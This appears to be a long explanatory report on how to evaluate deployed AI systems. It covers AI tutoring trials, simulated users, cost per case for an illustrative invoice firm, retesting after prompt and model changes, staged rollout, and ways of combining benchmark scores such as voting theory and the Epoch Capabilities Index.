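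Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. The extra practice probably explains most of the effect, although the tutor may also have contributed. The Sierra Leone trial is similarly ambiguous because it introduced devices, pair work and a new lesson structure along with Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but the control classes didn't get a version of the new lessons without AI, so the 0.258 SD is the combined effect of all these changes.

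Maryland's result looks the most alarming but is the hardest to believe. The university assigned a "virtual study assistant", which used GPT-4o and the instructor's course materials, to half of a group of 30 instructors and used the other half as a control group. The 30 instructors taught 2,379 students in total. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant among sections of the same course and 0.29 SD lower across all courses, though the second difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities.

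*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that a tool so few students used could not plausibly have done this much damage. If the assistant affected only the 15% who tried it, a fall of 0.29 SD across all students would require an average loss of 1.9 SD per user, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. About 40% of users had only one session. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access but never used the assistant.

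Something else probably lowered the grades. Each group had only 15 instructors, so a few strict graders or a few courses with fewer online quizzes could have moved the averages. Instructors may also have taught differently once they had the assistant. That would be an effect of introducing the assistant, but not of students talking to it. The provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had produced no clear findings. The study does show convincingly that students mostly ignored an optional assistant, and that those who used it seldom wanted tutoring. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. Only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students toward an answer, instead of supplying it, at the end of the term.

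The trials differ most visibly in what the teachers did. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around the tool. In Tennessee, they supervised the practice but left students to ask for help, and in Maryland most instructors kept the default settings. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a fourth study, fits the pattern. It reports a gain of 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes and students sat exams without AI. Still, the trials also differ in country, age group, subject and model, so the teachers' role is a plausible but unproven explanation.

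The right outcome to measure also depends on the application. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that students do better while they have AI, but that results are mixed when they later work without it. A school wants students to learn, so it has to test them without the tool. The invoice firm mainly wants good letters and can measure those with the tool in use. But its clerks also have to notice when a draft leaves out the tax, and they may get worse at this if they never work out an amount themselves. The firm could repeat the test with planted errors after six months to find out.

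### When simulated users can stand in for people

Trials with people are slow, so evaluators often have a second model play the user. This works best for testing how the system itself behaves. A simulated clerk can send 500 requests overnight to test whether the tool asks for a missing delivery note, loses track of the supplier after ten messages or crashes on an empty reply. Evaluators can also use it to compare two versions of a prompt under identical conditions, so that real clerks don't waste time on the version that fails.

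Simulated users are a much less reliable measure of how people will cope. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but those conversations did not predict the failures they found with human participants. One possible reason, based on the Tennessee records, is that a model playing a student will normally ask a question when told to seek help, while most real students didn't ask. A simulation with cooperative students could have given Khanmigo an excellent score and missed the main finding of the trial. Simulations also miss errors caused by fatigue, such as a tired clerk approving a letter without reading it.

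A firm can use simulated users in place of people once it has checked them against people on the same outcome. Suppose the firm has tested four versions of its letter tool with clerks, and simulated clerks rank them in the same order. A random ranking would match 1 time in 24. The firm should also check that both groups run into the same kinds of trouble, because the rankings can match even when some failures occur only with people. With that evidence, it can use the simulation to screen small changes to the same tool. It still has to measure time, satisfaction and the rate at which clerks catch errors with real clerks, and it has to test with people again when the users are a new group or the screen is redesigned.

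### Whether trials are out of date when they appear

Critics of such trials object that the technology has changed by the time anyone reads the results, and they are largely right. Bean's study appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, Maryland's assistant used GPT-4o, and METR's developers worked with tools from early 2025. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and it later redesigned the tutor because students weren't seeking its help. A buyer can't learn from any of these trials how large a current product's effect would be.

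Some of the findings still apply after newer models make the numbers outdated. Better models lower the failure rate in the break-even formula, but a clerk still has to read a letter before approving it, and a student who never opens an AI tutor doesn't benefit from a more capable one.

Evaluators can also build a protocol once and reuse it for each new model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training software run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse to take part or withhold tasks. However, the design measures only the improvement from one model to the next, not how much either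 helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used only one task, which had a clearer measure of success than most jobs do.

*StudentBench* (2026) is a reusable protocol for testing AI tutors. It assigned students to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor, and compared their gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Each AI tutor is a model with two standard prompts, so researchers can add a new model without redesigning the study. *StudentBench* claims in its title that AI and human tutoring yield equivalent gains, but its test for equivalence is loose. The test requires the 90% interval for the difference to stay within 0.25 SD either way, and 0.25 SD is almost the entire gain in Sierra Leone.

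Another response is to run small trials often. Google and Fab AI kept their trial to eight weeks for this reason and plan a series of trials in several countries. They let the model change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro partway through, as it would in any classroom, so their result applies to a changing product and can't be attributed to either model. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes small, practitioner-led randomised trials that compare Medly, an AI tutor for British science exams, with students' usual revision.

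Small trials are imprecise, and pooling them helps only if the effect stays the same from one trial to the next. If the invoice firm repeated its 80-letter trial every quarter and the tool's benefit didn't change, pooling four trials would halve the standard error from 1.3 minutes to less than 0.7. But if a new model doubled the saving in the third quarter, the pooled estimate would overstate the old version's saving and understate the current one's.

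## Choosing a system and testing it again after changes

After testing, the invoice firm may have two or three configurations that all produce acceptable work. One might be cheaper to run, another might need fewer repairs, and a third might make fewer of the mistakes that clerks overlook. The firm first applies its gates, then puts a price on the remaining differences. As before, all figures about the firm are invented.

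### Expected cost per case

Suppose the firm has tested three configurations for its letters to suppliers. One stores delivery notes on a server that the firm's contracts forbid, so the firm drops it, however good its letters are. That leaves A and B, which the firm can compare by what an average letter costs:

expected cost = running cost + checking cost + (share of drafts that fail × repair cost)

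If a clerk's time costs €0.80 a minute, the four minutes of prompting and checking in the earlier example cost €3.20, and a ten-minute repair costs €8. The head of accounts accepts 60% of A's drafts and 80% of B's.

| Cost per letter | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | €0.02 | €0.40 |
| Prompting and checking | €3.20 | €3.20 |
| Repairs | 40% × €8 = €3.20 | 20% × €8 = €1.60 |
| **Expected cost** | **€6.42** | **€5.20** |

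B costs 20 times as much to run as A but is €1.22 cheaper per letter once the clerk's time is included. The clerk's time costs so much more than the model that B would still be the better choice even if A were free to run.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with AI agents in use or in a pilot. The teams typically tried the most powerful models they could get and chose among them by results, because the running cost was negligible next to the pay of the nurses or engineers the agents helped. Price matters more when the volume is large and nobody checks each output. One team's agent handled so much work that the team trained an open-weight model to run on its company's own hardware.

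### Rare errors that nobody catches

The table leaves out mistakes that the clerk doesn't notice. Suppose some letters cite the wrong invoice, the supplier ignores them, and the firm loses an average of €500 on each. If this happens with 1% of A's letters and 2% of B's, missed errors add €5 to the cost of each of A's letters and €10 to B's. A then costs €11.42 a letter and B costs €15.20, which reverses their order. B's 20-point lead in accepted drafts saves only €1.60 a letter, less than the €5 added by each percentage point of missed errors. A is cheaper once a missed error costs more than €122.

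B can write better drafts and still let more errors through, because the rate of missed errors depends on the clerks too:

missed errors = share of drafts with a serious error × share of those errors that clerks miss

If 4% of A's drafts contain a serious error and clerks miss a quarter of those errors, 1% of A's drafts get past the clerks with a serious error. If 3% of B's drafts contain one but clerks miss two-thirds of them, perhaps because the prose is polished, the figure for B is 2%. The firm therefore has to run its test with planted errors separately for each configuration.

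It should also calculate the cost of its current process. A clerk takes 12 minutes to write a letter by hand, which costs €9.60. That is less than the cost with either configuration, but it leaves out the clerks' own mistakes. If 0.5% of their letters cite the wrong invoice, the cost rises to €12.10 per letter, slightly more than A's. Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with existing software or human work.

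The firm won't know these rates precisely, because reliably telling 1% from 2% would take more than 2,000 letters per configuration. Making the errors rarer is a better use of its time. A short program could compare the invoice number and amount in each letter with the firm's records. If the program caught 90% of the serious errors that clerks miss, A would cost €6.92 and B €6.20, making B the better choice again.

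Simple checks like this can replace much more elaborate ones. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a team of agents that matched nine PDF invoices with a company's expense records. One agent reviewed another's code and sent it back until it extracted the missing invoice numbers, which took four attempts. Without the review, three extraction errors would have produced tables with the right columns but empty cells, and a company can't detect duplicates without invoice numbers. The review was useful, but a rule that the invoice-number field can't be empty would have caught the same fault with almost no work.

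### Why the parts need testing together

Choosing the best model for each part of a configuration doesn't always produce the best configuration. Teo reports a counterexample in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, which the World Economic Forum published in August 2026. Teo and a co-author built a system of agents that investigates errors in supplier invoices, resolves those it can and passes the rest to a person. They ran four model configurations on the same 44 invoices and measured accuracy, computation and time.

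The premium configuration, which combined the strongest reasoning model with a premium document reader, did worst. It resolved 91% of the invoices, compared with 95% for a budget configuration and 100% for a mid-priced one. Every failure occurred in detecting duplicates, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model reasoned for too long and gave hedged answers on borderline matches that the others flagged.

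The article draws on a master's project at MIT. The sponsor processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year and asked to remain unnamed, although MIT's *Rui Yang Teo*, a student profile, describes it as a Fortune 100 healthcare company. In a test on 44 invoices, the premium configuration failed on four and the mid-priced one on none. If the two were equally good, all four failures would still fall on the same configuration one time in eight. Teo accepts that the sample is too small for a final ranking, but the test does show that a buyer can't assume the most expensive configuration will perform best.

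Teo's result on document reading is more useful for planning a test. One configuration kept the premium agent but used a cheaper model to read the documents. Computation per invoice rose by about 68% because the agent had to clean up messy text before starting on the invoice. This extra work can outweigh the saving from a cheaper reader. Suppose the agent costs €0.10 per invoice and the reader €0.05. A €0.01 reader would save €0.04, but the agent's cost would rise to €0.168 and the total from €0.15 to about €0.18. Testing the two readers without the agent would show only the saving.

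A smaller reasoning model can also cost more than its price suggests if it needs more steps to finish a task. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) tested models on matching invoices with other records. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed an average of 20.7 steps per task, while a 14-billion-parameter version needed 8.6. The smaller model would have to cost less than half as much per step to be cheaper per task.

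Teo also compared a simple pipeline, in which agents work in a fixed order, with a design in which a supervisor checks each output and can send it back. The supervisor made the system slower and more expensive, but both designs resolved the same invoices. However, the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo expects that second attempts may help with ambiguous cases.

Two other tests also give mixed support to designs with more agents. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divided a tax task among agents in several ways and ran each design five times on 40 cases. As the number of agents rose, accuracy increased from 72% to 83%, levelled off, then fell to 77%. One of the designs that reached 83% beat a cheaper alternative by 7.5 points but used 14% more tokens and took 42% longer. Such a gain would be worthwhile for the firm's letters, because it would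 save €0.60 in repairs and add less than €0.06 to B's running cost. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent wrote reports about three times faster than a group of agents and at half the cost. Practitioners rated the single agent's report higher in one scenario and the group's higher in the other.

The candidates should include ordinary software. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) compared a conventional program with a single agent and a group of agents. In the first run, the program issued 24 outputs, the single agent 14 and the group 7. After revisions, each issued 24 outputs that met the requirements equally well, but model charges were zero for the program, $2.13 for the single agent and $5.63 for the group. These figures exclude the labour of writing and maintaining the program,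 which can be expensive when inputs vary as much as supplier invoices do.

### Retesting after a change

The firm's choice is valid only for the configuration it tested. Someone will later reword the prompt, the provider will replace the model, or a software update will change how the library handles dates. Any of these changes can break something that used to work.

In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general advice to short, task-specific prompts, a change that most developers would expect to be harmless. An original prompt might ask the model to return only JSON with certain fields. The advice in the "improved" version included rules to leave out introductions, cite sources and refuse forbidden requests. Commey ran both versions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

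| Task | Cases | Llama 3, before and after | Qwen 2.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | 20 | 100% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Answering from given sources | 15 | 93.3% → 80% | 93.3% → 86.7% |
| Following instructions | 15 | 53.3% → 66.7% | 46.7% → 53.3% |

Each of Llama's changes is only two cases, so the percentages are very rough. The results still illustrate why a firm should report each task separately. Qwen passed 41 of the 50 cases with either prompt, so its overall score would have shown no change.

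Commey then added the parts of the new prompt one at a time. A general sentence about following instructions had no effect. Adding the rules to the user's prompt made Llama worse at extraction, while answers based on sources got worse only with the full system prompt. Commey argues that pressure to be helpful encouraged the models to add claims that weren't in the sources. Five repeats of every case gave identical outputs, which rules out chance variation between runs.

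A later version of the paper has 30 cases per task, many of them generated from templates, and scores extraction more strictly. The first version accepted valid JSON inside other text, while the later one requires the whole reply to be valid JSON. Under this rule, the full improved prompt raised Llama's extraction score from 0 to 28 out of 30 and Qwen's from 4 to 30, reversing the original finding on extraction. Both models still got worse at answering from sources, with Llama falling from 19 to 16 and Qwen from 26 to 16, so that finding is more robust. The invoice firm should make its test exactly as strict as its accounting software, or it may reject a prompt that would have helped.

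Commey proposes a "Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite" for catching such changes. Every application needs a fixed set of test cases, a record of prompt and model versions, automatic checks, and a sample graded by people to confirm that the checks measure the right thing. A system that answers from documents also needs a list of the correct sources, logs of what it retrieved, citation checks, and some questions that the documents can't answer. For agents, the suite also includes records of each task, tool call and approval, and the results of trial runs in an isolated environment.

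Commey recommends 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run after every change. This is a sensible start, but a set this small can miss rare faults, so the firm should add a case whenever it finds a new kind of fault in live use. The firm doesn't need to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | What the firm should retest |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The fixed cases, with an unedited rerun for comparison |
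| Model version | All gates, a fresh sample of invoices, and the clerks' test with planted errors |
| Library or decoding engine | Valid form first, then a field-by-field comparison of records |
| Document reader | The whole configuration, including its cost per invoice |
| Screen design or staff | Checking time and errors missed, with clerks |

A new model needs the fullest retest because it may make different mistakes, which clerks haven't learned to look for. Suppose the old model got 293 of 300 invoices right and the new one gets 295. The new model corrects five of the old model's seven errors but makes three new ones, all by recording credit notes as ordinary invoices. If the firm pays a €400 credit note instead of deducting it, it loses €800. Accuracy has improved, but the firm can't switch until it has a check that catches credit notes.

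Providers sometimes update a model without notice, so the firm should request a fixed version where it can. Otherwise, it can run 20 familiar invoices every morning and look for changes in the results. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that developers who use several agents keep testing a single agent as well. A stronger model may make the other agents unnecessary, and a rising score for the group can hide that the single agent has improved faster. It also recommends deciding, before the comparison starts, which runs will count. The invoice firm can apply this to upgrades by writing down, before it sees any results, what would make it switch.

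### Releasing a system in stages

Even a careful test uses old invoices, so the firm should start using the new configuration gradually.

1. **Parallel running.** The configuration processes every incoming invoice for six weeks, but none of its records reach the accounting software. Clerks work as before, and a program lists the differences. For each one, a second clerk decides which record is right without knowing whether a colleague or the model produced it.
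2. **Limited use with review.** The firm starts with invoices under €500 from 40 regular suppliers, and a clerk approves every record. This is the first chance to see how clerks behave when the model's answer is already on the screen.
3. **Wider use with monitoring.** The firm adds suppliers and larger amounts in steps. It keeps the old process ready and decides in advance which results would make it go back.

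Many of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study started cautiously too. Some released their agents to employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were close by. One agent could write reports on software failures but not change the live system, so engineers decided what to do about each report.

Once the system is in wider use, the firm can track overrides, where a clerk rejects the model's value or choice of approver, along with the minutes clerks spend on corrections and complaints from suppliers and managers. With 500 invoices a week and a usual override rate of 3%, the firm would expect about 15 overrides each week, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. A week with 27 or more would be a good reason to investigate. The firm should also count overrides by supplier, because one new invoice layout can cause many errors without raising the total much.

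Each of these signals can be misleading. Clerks may override the model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking its output. Complaints can miss overpayments, since a supplier underpaid by €840 will call, but one overpaid by that amount may not. Complaints can also arrive late. One team, whose agent helped prepare requests for insurance approval, learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

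The firm therefore needs to check some records that nobody has questioned. Two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study had a model rate its confidence in each output. Experts reviewed the outputs with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings. If the invoice firm accepted 1,800 high-confidence records a month and checked 5% of them, a clerk would check 90. If 1% of the accepted records contained errors, the clerk would still find none in about 40% of months, so a month with no errors found is weak evidence that the firm can reduce its checks.

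### What teams do in practice

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in use or in a pilot. Among those who answered about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions.

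These figures describe common practice, but they don't show that it works. The researchers found participants through their own networks and at AI events. They studied deployed systems, so projects that failed before release are missing. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation. The data are from April to November 2025, and teams may give newer models more freedom.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at smaller teams. It draws on interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who evaluate products based on language models. Twelve of them started with informal "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging the results by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, but several found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons nearly useless. In legal research, for example, an answer can be wrong in many specific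 ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one. Watching users was more informative. One interviewee recalled technical staff calling an odd response a bug while the user was delighted with it.

The paper's title refers to a problem that came up in these interviews. Teams had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model was at fault. The invoice firm can look for the cause by rerunning the failed cases with one part changed at a time. Suppose it takes 20 misread invoices, has a clerk type out their text correctly and gives that text to the same agent. If 15 of the records are now right, while rerunning the system unchanged fixes only one, the document reader is the likely cause, and a more expensive reasoning model would probably waste money.

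## Comparing results across applications

The invoice firm's tests measure how well its configuration handles supplier invoices. A hospital that wants to automate insurance claims might hope to learn from the firm's results, and a researcher might want to rank models on both jobs and many others, but neither can directly compare percentages from different applications. The figures for the firm, the hospital and systems A and B are all invented.

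### Why the percentages don't match up

Evaluators often use the same word for different measures. In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, a 2025 bioinformatics study, three models wrote ten workflows for analysing genetic data. Its two authors, one with more than five years of experience with such workflows and the other with more than nine, judged each workflow for correctness, completeness and usability. They rated workflows as more usable if they had explanatory comments, which help novices. Their usability ratings are expert opinions, whereas the invoice firm measures usability by the minutes its clerks spend on each invoice. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, just as developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

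"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Shapiro and colleagues gave partial credit to an invoice record with one wrong field, but the head of accounts might reject the whole record.

Two organisations that measure the same thing may need different scores on it. If the head of accounts accepts 80% of letter drafts, a clerk spends an average of 6 minutes on a letter instead of 12. But if the firm paid only 80% of its invoices correctly, it would make 400 wrong payments a month.

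Results also depend on the configuration tested, so they may not hold for the same model in another application. The bioinformatics study began with a plain request and used more elaborate prompts only when the workflow was incomplete or wrong. One model could therefore produce its final workflow from a single sentence, while another needed step-by-step guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on Galaxy, a platform with a graphical interface, and DeepSeek-V3 did best on Nextflow, where users write scripts. The study used a different set of five workflows for each platform, so the change in the top model could be due to the platform, the tasks or chance.

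Finally, outsiders often can't repeat an application test. The invoice firm can't publish its suppliers' invoices, and nobody else can apply the head of accounts' judgment. If another firm follows the same procedure and gets 90% instead of 97%, the cause could be harder invoices, a stricter grader or a mistake in either test.

Publishing the cases would make replication easier, but developers could then train on them. An independent evaluator can avoid this by keeping the cases private and testing every model on them. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST is taking this approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Buyers would then have to trust NIST's choice of data. A firm can do something similar on a small scale by having an outside accountant grade 50 of its records under a confidentiality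 agreement. It can then publish how often the accountant agreed with its own grader.

### What an average assumes

Even if evaluators have comparable scores for two systems on two applications, they still have to decide how to combine the scores.

| System | Letters | Contract review | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 48 | 64 | 62.0 |

The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, so B's is √(80 × 48), or 62.0. A has the higher arithmetic mean because its 10-point lead on letters is larger than B's 8-point lead on contracts. B has the higher geometric mean because that mean depends on the ratios between scores, and B's contract score is 20% higher than A's, while A's letter score is only 12.5% higher than B's.

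Neither mean is the correct one in general. The arithmetic mean treats a point as equally valuable everywhere, and the simple version also gives both applications the same weight. If letters get a weight of *w* and contracts get the rest, A's lead is

10*w* − 8(1 − *w*)

This is positive when *w* is more than about 0.44. An organisation that mostly writes letters should prefer A, and one that mostly reviews contracts should prefer B.

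The geometric mean penalises a system that does very badly at one job, which makes sense if the organisation needs both jobs done. But its ranking can depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. A fails on 10% of letters and 60% of contracts, for a geometric mean of 24.5. B fails on 20% and 52%, for a mean of 32.2. A now looks better because it has the lower failure score. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking whether the evaluator counts successes or failures.

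A buyer who can use both systems does not need an average. Using A for letters and B for contracts gives scores of 90 and 48, which is better than using either system for both tasks.

### What voting theory implies

Ranking models over many applications resembles an election in which each application ranks the candidates. Suppose three applications rank three models as follows.

| Application | Best | Middle | Worst |
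|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | X | Y | Z |
| Contracts | Y | Z | X |
| Invoices | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on two of the three applications, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Each one loses to another on two applications, so majority comparisons can't produce an overall winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. He showed that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions. If every voter prefers X to Y, the rule must rank X above Y. The order of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two. And no single voter may dictate the result.

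For AI rankings, the theorem means any method that uses only each application's ranking will have at least one of these faults. Under some methods, for example, adding a new model can reverse the order of two older models whose results haven't changed.

But the theorem doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. If models come in nearly the same order on every application, most reasonable methods will agree. Scores also contain more information than rankings. If a point means the same thing in every application, the arithmetic mean satisfies the theorem's conditions, restated for scores. The point must have this common meaning, because Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if each voter's scores (here, each application's) have their own arbitrary zero and unit.

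Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is also irrelevant to many buyers. A firm that only processes invoices wants the invoice results alone to determine its choice. The disagreement over A and B comes from different assumptions about the value of a point. It isn't an example of Arrow's theorem, which requires at least three options.

### Which work should count

Choosing which applications to include is a form of weighting, since any work left out has a weight of zero. Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call this kind of selection a mistake in *GDPx*, which the newsletter and research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026 to track the best models. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where those models bring a high return. GDPx's 11 domains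 therefore include quantitative trading and AI research but not government, real estate or insurance.

GDPx's choice of domains suits a test of progress at the frontier. As Kan and colleagues point out, many tasks already aren't worth the price of a top model, so including them would add little. But the choice relies on a forecast of where AI will be valuable, which could be wrong, and it makes the total a poor measure of AI's usefulness across the economy. Mercor's map of benchmark coverage showed that benchmarks already neglected office jobs, and GDPx wasn't designed to fill that gap.

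The results of SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* also show that a single total can hide differences between domains. On the launch leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6. But Carbon was best in biology and software engineering, and Astra was best in materials science. Nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, so those domains had almost no effect on the ranking, whatever their nominal weight.

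Safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, sometimes intervene in cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, so Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves these fields out. It also gives partial credit on the hardest tasks. They think either leaderboard is arguably correct. A refusal is as useless to a biology lab as a wrong answer, but a researcher measuring what a model can do should treat the two differently.

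By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led the main leaderboard with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. If each of the 206 tasks counted equally, that lead would be about six tasks. A buyer in one of the 11 domains would learn more from that domain's results, although each domain has fewer than 19 tasks on average.

### A shared vocabulary and fuller reports

Evaluators could avoid many of these misunderstandings if they agreed on what to call their measures. In February 2026, Levinson and Feldman proposed a vocabulary called the Language Model Utility Taxonomy, or LUX. It divides a model's usefulness into four domains, each with narrower dimensions and components. A web tool links each component to existing metrics.

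| Domain | Dimensions | Example from the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Task validity, stability | Whether the total is right, and right every time |
| Interaction | Workflow, presentation, traceability | Whether a clerk can see where on the page a value came from |
| Operations | Cost, efficiency | What the firm pays per invoice at the end of a busy month |
| Governance | Policy enforcement, security | Whether bank details stay on permitted servers |

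The taxonomy is a useful checklist because it covers things that an accuracy test misses. It also makes vague claims more precise. For example, the bioinformatics experts' view of explanatory comments would fall under presentation, and a test of how clerks use the screen would fall under workflow. But Levinson and Feldman, who describe the taxonomy as "a flexible framework, not a metric", give up a common score for this breadth. Two evaluators can pick different metrics for the same component, and the taxonomy doesn't rank the components.

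Standard reports would help more, because readers could see whether two results are comparable at all. A useful report describes the configuration, the cases, the graders, the acceptance standard and the uncertainty. The invoice firm could write:

> We tested model version 4.2 with prompt 17 and schema mode off. We drew 300 invoices at random from the past 12 months and did not show them to the developer. One clerk, who did not build the system, graded every record against our written standard. A second clerk graded 50 of the records and agreed with the first on 48. Of the 300 records, 293 met the standard (97.7%, with a 95% interval from 95.3% to 98.9%).

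The hospital could learn from this that the firm tested ordinary invoices rather than difficult ones, and that nobody outside the firm checked the grades.

Shapiro and colleagues follow two practices that more evaluators should adopt. They fixed their analysis plan before the main runs, which made it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards. They also based their sample size on distinct inputs rather than runs, because running the same invoice 18 times doesn't show how a system handles 18 different invoices. They cite proposals for "evaluation cards", which record where a test came from and what it covers.

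Governments are also working on common practices. The network of institutes that wrote *Best Practice* has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Fuller reports take time to write and can reveal trade secrets. Many teams in Pan and colleagues' study could not produce them because they had no fixed test cases. Even a perfect report doesn't make results on letters comparable with results on contracts, and it may only show that the two have nothing in common.

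### Money, time and human baselines

To combine results from different applications, evaluators need a unit that means the same in each. For a business, the obvious unit is money. Suppose the firm handles equal numbers of letters and contracts, and a failed letter costs €8 to repair while a failed contract review costs €100.

| System | Failed letters | Failed contracts | Average cost of failure per case |
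|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% × €8 = €0.80 | 60% × €100 = €60 | €30.40 |
| B | 20% × €8 = €1.60 | 52% × €100 = €52 | €26.80 |

B is cheaper here, and it stays cheaper as long as a failed contract costs more than 1.25 times as much as a failed letter. Weighting the results by cost and volume is less arbitrary than taking a simple average, but the costs differ between firms. Another firm might have a lawyer check every contract, so that a failure costs only €9, and then A and B would be nearly equal. Some harms, such as a delay in a patient's treatment, also have no agreed price.

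Time saved is easier to measure than money saved and doesn't depend on local wages. Saving 5 minutes on each of 80 letters frees 400 minutes, while saving 1 minute on each of 2,000 invoices frees 2,000 minutes. But an hour of the finance director's time is worth more to the firm than an hour of a temporary worker's, and the time saved doesn't measure whether the work got worse.

A human baseline is the performance of people who do the same job as the system. GDPval's graders use one when they compare a model's file with a professional's. The comparison is easy to understand, but the result depends heavily on which people the evaluators choose. Mercor's junior accountants scored poorly on its tasks, and senior accountants would presumably have scored higher. If the people in the baseline do poorly, a system can match them and still be unfit for use.

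Using human baselines can even change which system wins. Suppose clerks score 100 on the letters and lawyers score 50 on the contracts. As percentages of the human scores, A gets 90 and 80, and B gets 80 and 96. B now has the higher arithmetic mean, 88 to 85, although neither system has changed. B has the higher geometric mean with or without the baseline, because multiplying every score on one application by the same number can't change how the geometric mean ranks the systems. This is a good reason to use the geometric mean for ratios to a baseline, despite its trouble with failure rates.

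Statistical units are also hard to compare across applications. In the trials of AI tutors, a standard deviation in course grades at Maryland doesn't represent the same amount of learning as one on a mathematics test in Sierra Leone.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers in educational testing have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their main tool is item response theory, which the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes as a way to distinguish true ability from test difficulty. Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped write, but Epoch owns the index.

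Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Test 2 links them. Its results help show which model is stronger, and this in turn helps show how hard tests 1 and 3 are. With many models and tests, a computer can estimate everything at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating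 models close to that difficulty and worse at separating models far from it.

Epoch fits the formula with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model's ability is above or below the test's difficulty. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

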